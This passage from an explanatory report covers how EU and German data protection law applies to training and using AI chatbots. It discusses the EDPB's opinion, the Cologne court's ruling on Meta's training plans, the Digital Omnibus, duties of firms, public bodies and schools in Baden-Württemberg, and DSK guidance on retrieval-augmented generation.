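Sensitive data are the hardest problem. According to the Court of Justice, a single sensitive item can bring a whole dataset under the stricter rules of Article 9 GDPR. Developers can hardly check automatically whether each person who appears in scraped text deliberately made their illness or political views public. The office also requires an exception under Article 9, so the factors it counts in favour of training when balancing interests cannot alone make training on a web-scale dataset lawful.

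### The EDPB's answers

The EDPB uses the same three conditions in Opinion 28/2024 and likewise accepts that developing a chatbot can be a legitimate interest. It is more cautious about what people can expect to happen to their data. It says that people often cannot understand what a complex AI system might do with their data, and that a developer's publishing information about a use is not enough on its own to make that use foreseeable.

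The opinion gives developers more practical advice on reducing the risks than the discussion paper does. According to Tsakiliotis, the EDPB thinks that safeguards beyond those the GDPR already requires can make training lawful even if the interests of the people concerned would otherwise prevail. Developers could replace or mask identifying details, leave time between collecting data and using them, and let people opt out before training without giving reasons. When scraping, they could respect websites' signals refusing automated copying and keep a list of people who object. Tsakiliotis doubts whether better security can compensate people for losing control over their data. An unconditional opt-out returns some control, but only to people who know about the training.

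The EDPB also considers models that were trained unlawfully. If the model still contains personal data and the developer goes on to use it, the authority must examine case by case whether the earlier breach makes the later use unlawful. If another company uses the model, that company should have checked appropriately whether the developer trained it lawfully, for example by looking at the sources of the data and any findings by courts or authorities. If the developer has truly anonymised the model and its later use involves no personal data, the earlier breach does not affect that use. Authorities can still punish the original breach and, if proportionate, order the developer to delete the dataset or even the model.

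Ruschemeier takes the stricter view that if a model can produce personal data and there was no legal basis for collecting its training data, there is none for generating its output either. Under that rule, a small firm in Stuttgart could not lawfully use such a model if its maker in California had scraped the data unlawfully. The EDPB's approach is less strict, but it still requires the firm to investigate how the training data was collected, and large developers disclose little about this.

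### Meta's AI training before the Cologne court

On 14 April 2025 Meta announced that it would train its AI on public content from adult users of Facebook and Instagram, and on their conversations with its chatbot. The data included profile pictures, comments, reviews and activity in public groups, according to the judgment published by Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the consumer organisation that brought the case. Training was to start on 27 May, about a year later than Meta had first planned. Meta relied on legitimate interests as its legal basis and informed users in its apps or by email. Loschelder (2025) reports that users had until 26 May to object.

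The consumer organisation applied to the higher regional court in Cologne for an urgent order to stop the training. It argued that Meta had no suitable legal basis and was violating the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on dominant online platforms. The court rejected the application on 23 May.

The court considered AI training a legitimate purpose and saw no equally effective alternative, because Meta needed large amounts of data that it could not reliably anonymise in full. When weighing the competing interests, it emphasised that the posts were already public and that search engines could find them. Users could object or make their posts private, and Meta removed direct identifiers such as names and email addresses. For sensitive data about third parties, the court drew on the Court of Justice's case law on search engines, under which the operator has to check such data only when the person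 concerned asks. It found no violation of the Digital Markets Act either.

In its annual report, LfDI Baden-Württemberg writes that its discussion paper, which is expressly not final, played an important role in the court's reasoning, alongside the EDPB's opinion and the search engine cases. The office concluded that the case showed an urgent need to discuss changes to European data and digital law on AI and platforms.

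The law firm Freshfields (2025) calls the court's decision convincing and points to the safeguards Meta developed with the Irish data protection authority. But an objection Ruschemeier raised before the ruling applies to the comparison with search engines. A search engine can remove a link, whereas a language model composes new text for every question, and its operator cannot reliably correct future answers.

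The ruling is also of limited help to companies that scrape the web. Meta could notify its own users and offer them a way to object, but OpenAI could not do this for everyone mentioned on the web pages it copied. Tsakiliotis, though, would require a company like Meta to ask for consent. The ruling in the urgent proceedings is final, but the court made only a preliminary assessment, and Facultas (2025) notes that full proceedings could raise new points.

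Accounts differ on the Hamburg authority's role. Taylor Wessing (2025) cites press reports that the authority had opened urgent proceedings to stop Meta, for at least three months, from training on the data of people in Germany. According to Facultas, the authority told the court at the hearing on 22 May that Meta's plan was legally unobjectionable. Pesch (2025) cites two independent sources who say that at the hearing the authority also expressly gave up its view that language models contain no personal data.

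### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to several EU digital laws. It would amend the GDPR to state that companies may rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI, unless the interests of the people concerned outweigh theirs or another law requires consent. Companies would have to limit the data they use, inform people better and give them an unconditional right to object. The change would confirm that developers can use this legal basis for training, but they would still have to balance the interests case by case, so the uncertainty that Keber's office describes in its paper would largely remain.

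The DSK called for new legal bases for AI in December 2025. A few weeks later, Keber objected to the fast-track procedure in his interview with heise online. He said that an omnibus was originally meant for correcting typos, that rushing fundamental changes could make the law worse, and that some of the proposals would not increase legal certainty.

The two positions are compatible. The DSK wants legislators to write rules for AI, and Keber wants them to take enough time and protect people's rights in the process. The drawback of his objection is that a separate reform would probably take longer, and companies and courts would have to keep using the balancing test until then. His criticism would be more useful to legislators if he had also said which legal basis for training he would accept.

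The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must agree on the text before it can become law. The changes to the GDPR were still pending when Keber gave the interview in early 2026, and he said the DSK wanted to contribute constructively.

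## What companies and public bodies must do before using a chatbot

A company that buys access to a chatbot is responsible for the personal data its staff type in and for what they do with the chatbot's answers, even though the company usually had no part in training it. The provider's share of this responsibility depends on who decides why and how to process the data.

### Who is responsible

Two organisations that handle the same data can each be responsible for their own part, for example when a publisher gives texts to an AI developer who alone decides what to do with them. In its discussion paper, LfDI Baden-Württemberg says two companies may be joint controllers if they combine their datasets to train a shared system. They need not make every decision jointly, as long as their decisions complement each other and noticeably affect why and how the data is processed. The office also considers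 whether the processing would be possible without one of them. Joint controllers must agree on who informs people and who handles their requests, but a person can still turn to either company.

The office's main example of a processor is a cloud provider that runs an online diagnostic system, into which a dermatologist enters patients' data. As long as the provider only returns results, it acts on the dermatologist's instructions and needs no legal basis of its own. Once it also uses the data to improve the system, it is pursuing its own purpose and is no longer just a processor. The dermatologist and the provider then each need a legal basis.

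What the contract calls the provider doesn't settle the matter. The office advises checking whether the agreement matches what actually happens to the data.

### A firm that pastes customer emails into a chatbot

Suppose a heating company in Stuttgart wants its staff to paste customers' emails into a chatbot that drafts replies. The company is the controller because it chose the purpose and the tool. It should first write down the purpose. "Answering enquiries" covers drafting replies, but not ranking customers by how often they complain.

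Establishing a legal basis is harder. A company's contract with the chatbot provider cannot serve as the legal basis for processing its customers' data, and LfDI Baden-Württemberg expressly says this applies to typing someone else's name into an AI system. The company's contract with the customer hardly helps either, since a clerk can answer an email about a broken boiler without a chatbot. The office is more open to relying on a contract in medicine, where AI-supported skin cancer screening may be part of a treatment contract if patients can foresee it and learn how it works.

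That leaves legitimate interests and the balancing test. Faster replies are a plausible interest, but the company may enter only the data it needs. A chatbot can draft a reply about a boiler without the customer's name, address or account number, so staff should remove them first. If a customer writes that she needs heating urgently because she is having chemotherapy, the email contains health data, and legitimate interests alone are not enough. The simplest solution is for staff to answer such emails themselves.

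The company also needs a data processing contract with the provider and may only use a provider that offers sufficient guarantees of data protection. It should check whether the provider trains on inputs and, if so, turn the training off or choose another product. A clerk who uses a private account bypasses these arrangements. The GDPR's exemption for purely personal activities would not apply, because answering customers is work.

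A company that uses an American provider must also check the rules on sending data outside the EU, which the discussion paper does not cover. The EU-US Data Privacy Framework permits many such transfers. The EU's General Court dismissed a challenge to the Framework on 3 September 2025, according to LfDI Baden-Württemberg's annual report for 2025. The French member of parliament who brought the case appealed to the Court of Justice, and the appeal was still pending when the office wrote its report.

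A company must tell customers in its privacy notice that a chatbot provider processes their emails, and why. According to the office, how well a company informs people can also indirectly affect the balancing test.

Finally, someone has to check the drafts. A sentence such as "your last two invoices are unpaid" may not relate to anyone until a clerk adds a customer's name. It then becomes a statement about that customer, who may suffer if it is false. The office therefore treats attaching an output to a person as new processing with a new risk.

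The company could also breach Article 22 GDPR if it let the chatbot refuse refunds by itself, because the article generally prohibits fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. The risk would be much the same if a clerk sent every refusal the chatbot drafted without reading it.

### The checklist and its gaps

The discussion paper ends with a ten-point checklist for controllers. Besides the questions above, it includes updating the record of processing activities, carrying out a data protection impact assessment, deciding whether the model itself contains personal data, and documenting all training data and their sources. The heating company can do little about the last two, because it cannot see what data the provider used to train the model.

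According to the checklist, even anonymising personal data requires a legal basis. If the company strips the names from old emails to build a collection of model answers, it is already processing personal data.

The checklist awkwardly puts the impact assessment before the question of who the controller is. A company should settle its role first, because the controller has to carry out the assessment. The office states that the paper does not cover impact assessments or data security, so a company has to look elsewhere for instructions on both.

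Staff need training as well. The annual report points out that since 2 February 2025 the AI Act has required organisations that use AI systems to make sure their staff know enough about AI.

Using a chatbot for job applications requires more care than using one for customer emails. An employer may be able to rely on the application process as a legal basis for entering applicants' data, but only if the system is suitable and no equally effective alternative interferes less with applicants' rights. According to LfDI Baden-Württemberg, a system that selects people poorly because of unsuitable training data does not meet these conditions. Employers can rarely rely on consent instead, because applicants and employees depend on them and may not feel free to refuse.

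### Public bodies and the general clause

A town hall has to answer much the same questions, but it cannot rely on legitimate interests when performing its tasks. Article 6(1)(e) GDPR instead covers processing necessary for a task in the public interest or for exercising official authority. EU, federal or state law must also provide a basis for the processing.

In Baden-Württemberg, public bodies can rely on section 4 of the state data protection act, a general clause that applies when no more specific law does. LfDI Baden-Württemberg interprets it narrowly in the discussion paper of October 2024. Another law must assign the task to the public body, and processing the data with AI must be strictly necessary for that task. Making the work easier or cheaper is not enough. Training a system or giving a provider data to train on will usually fail this test. A provider that uses the data only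 to answer the prompt may act as a processor.

Section 4 also permits only minor interference with people's rights. The office says a system whose workings nobody can fully explain may interfere too seriously, and the legislature would then have to pass a specific law.

A strict reading of these conditions would rule out most chatbots, because officials can write letters without them and nobody can fully explain how a large language model arrives at an answer. The office avoids this result by looking at each phase and purpose separately, but it gives no example of a chatbot that section 4 would allow in a town hall. An authority that wants to use one must therefore write a detailed legal justification without an example to follow.

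### Schools

Schools have a clearer position. Their statutory duty to educate, combined with section 4, can justify processing pupils' data in lessons, provided the interference is not too serious. The state's school act also permitted adaptive software that supports a pupil's learning path, with details to follow in a regulation.

According to the office's account of the law in 2024, schools may not enter health data or other specially protected data into AI systems, use AI to recognise emotions, or let a provider train AI on pupils' personal data. They also may not use AI for grading or equivalent assessments, so a teacher could have a chatbot explain fractions in a different way but not mark the class test.

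Parents' or pupils' consent would not solve the problem of automated grading. The office doubts that pupils can freely refuse a public authority such as a school, and says their right to education must not depend on consent. Schools must also teach staff and pupils enough about AI to use it competently. LfDI Baden-Württemberg says in its annual report that schools' need for advice has probably grown, particularly because of AI, but that it has lost three posts for this work and can no longer support schools as it did before.

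### The 2026 reform

Baden-Württemberg has since changed its data protection act. In the bill, *Gesetz zur Änderung des Landesdatenschutzgesetzes und anderer Gesetze* (Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, 2025), the government said it wanted to give public bodies the room a modern administration needs to process data, within the limits set by people's legitimate interests. The bill also contained a rule for testing and introducing automated administrative decisions.

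The state parliament passed the reform on 4 February 2026, and the act is dated 10 February (Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, *Gesetz zur Änderung des Landesdatenschutzgesetzes und anderer Gesetze*, 2026). Keber's office submitted a formal opinion on the draft (LfDI Baden-Württemberg, 2025) and says in its annual report that legal bases for AI played an essential part in the reform. Public bodies therefore have to check the amended act before relying on the discussion paper's account of section 4.

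According to a committee report issued two days before the vote, a speaker said that many people feared rules on AI in the justice system would differ from state to state and preferred a single rule for the whole country (Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, 2026).

### AI in the state administration

By then, the administration had been using AI for some time. At a conference in Esslingen on 3 June 2025, Keber presented an overview of 54 uses as of May 2024 (Keber 2025, *KI, Verwaltung, Informationsfreiheit*). They included many chatbots and tools for summarising texts, comparing documents and blacking out passages. Others helped process legal aid applications, handle objections related to the property tax reform and select tax cases for closer examination.

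Keber also devoted a slide to F13, an AI assistant meant for all public administrations. The legal requirements for such a tool depend largely on what officials use it for. Summarising a published regulation may involve hardly any personal data, but if an official uses the assistant to summarise a family's application for benefits, the authority needs a legal basis for entering the data, and the official must check whether the summary leaves out something that matters to the family. The results of software that selects taxpayers for examination can lead to action against individuals, so it probably needs a more specific law than software that blacks out names.

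### Finding the right guidance

LfDI Baden-Württemberg's *Orientierungshilfen-Navigator KI & Datenschutz (ONKIDA)* (2025) is an index to the advice available to organisations. Its table compares 13 guidance documents from German, other European and British authorities on ten GDPR topics, including accuracy, legal bases, automated decisions and impact assessments. Each cell shows whether a document covers the topic and, if so, on which page or in which paragraph.

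ONKIDA saves a company a lot of searching but does not summarise the advice. The office finds that the authorities interpret the law in broadly the same way. This is true of many everyday duties, but less so of whether a model contains personal data, on which Hamburg and the EDPB reached different conclusions.

The index also shows how the DSK's two general papers on AI differ. The guidance of May 2024 covers legal bases, responsibility, information for the people concerned and impact assessments, so the heating company should start there. The DSK wrote the guidance of June 2025 mainly for manufacturers and developers. It recommends technical and organisational measures for each phase of an AI system's development, but does not cover who the controller is. Buyers can still use it to prepare questions for sellers, such as how the product deletes data.

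The DSK set up a permanent working group on AI in early 2025. Keber's office co-chairs it with Rhineland-Palatinate's authority and helps prepare national guidance. LfDI Baden-Württemberg reports that the group is also working on data subject rights and unlawfully trained models. The group plans to examine legal bases for AI in public administration with another DSK working group, because each state has its own data protection act.

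### What RAG can and cannot fix

The working group's first guidance, published in October 2025, deals with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). This method gives a language model relevant passages from selected documents before it answers:

1. An organisation chooses its reference documents, such as manuals or administrative rules.
2. An embedding model converts passages from them into vectors, lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and a database stores these vectors.
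3. When a user asks a question, the system converts it into a vector too and searches for passages with a similar meaning.
4. The system adds these passages to the prompt, and the language model writes an answer.

If a customer asks the heating company about a guarantee, the chatbot can draw on the current guarantee terms instead of relying only on its training, which can reduce hallucinations. If the system also shows the passages it used, a clerk can compare them with the answer. Correcting or deleting a source document is much easier than removing information from a model, though the company should also delete the corresponding database entries.

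The DSK sees further benefits. Access rights can stop a clerk in the building department from retrieving youth welfare office files. Organisations can often use a model trained on less data, which leaves less personal data to extract from it, and run it on their own computers.

But RAG does not make a model lawful if its developer trained it unlawfully. Personal data in the model remain hard to erase, and its inner workings do not become more transparent. The system may also combine personal data from a document with data in the model, and so use them for a purpose the organisation never intended.

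A chatbot's answers are only as good as the documents it uses, so the organisation has to prepare them well and update them regularly. Even accurate documents do not guarantee an accurate answer, as Copilot's false claims about Martin Bernklau showed.

RAG may nevertheless help with the balancing test. If people's interests would outweigh those of a company using an ordinary chatbot, the company can examine whether RAG allows it to take protective measures beyond its legal duties. Running a smaller model in-house might count, depending on the case, but keeping customer records accurate would not, because the law already requires it.

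### Sandboxes and the duties of manufacturers

Keber also promotes the AI Act's regulatory sandboxes, because guidance cannot remove all uncertainty about a new system. His office co-founded MindBW, a network for this purpose that also includes health researchers, the Institute for Digital Ethics and the Applied AI Institute for Europe in Heilbronn. Keber told heise online that Baden-Württemberg already had more than 20 real-world laboratories. He said the sandboxes are new in their legal effect, which includes making it easier to reuse data.

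The interviewer asked whether so much freedom invited abuse. Keber said no, because the law still applies in a sandbox and every project has a fixed plan and end. He added that earlier laboratories had shown how problematic endless test phases can be.

This deals with tests that never finish, but not with the interests of people whose data a company reuses without asking them. The conditions in Article 59 of the AI Act are a better answer, and LfDI Baden-Württemberg stresses that a project must meet all of them. Someone also has to check that projects do. The office wants to expand its advice on AI and supervise sandboxes, which will be difficult if the state goes ahead with the staff cut that Scheibchen reports.

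Keber also argues that the final report from a sandbox gives companies legal certainty. The report should at least show how the authorities view a system, though a court could still disagree. A sandbox is of little use to a firm that only wants to buy a finished chatbot.

Keber's proposal, as DSK chair, to give manufacturers more responsibility matters more for such firms. The GDPR places its duties on controllers and processors, and a manufacturer that only sells software for others to run may be neither. The buyer then has to assess a product it did not design and often cannot inspect.

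One manufacturer could document its training data and provide safe default settings more efficiently than thousands of small firms could work out the same facts. The DSK's guidance of June 2025 already gives manufacturers technical advice, but Keber's proposal would require a change in the law. Even then, the heating company would have to decide which emails its staff may paste into the chatbot and make sure someone reads the replies before they go out.
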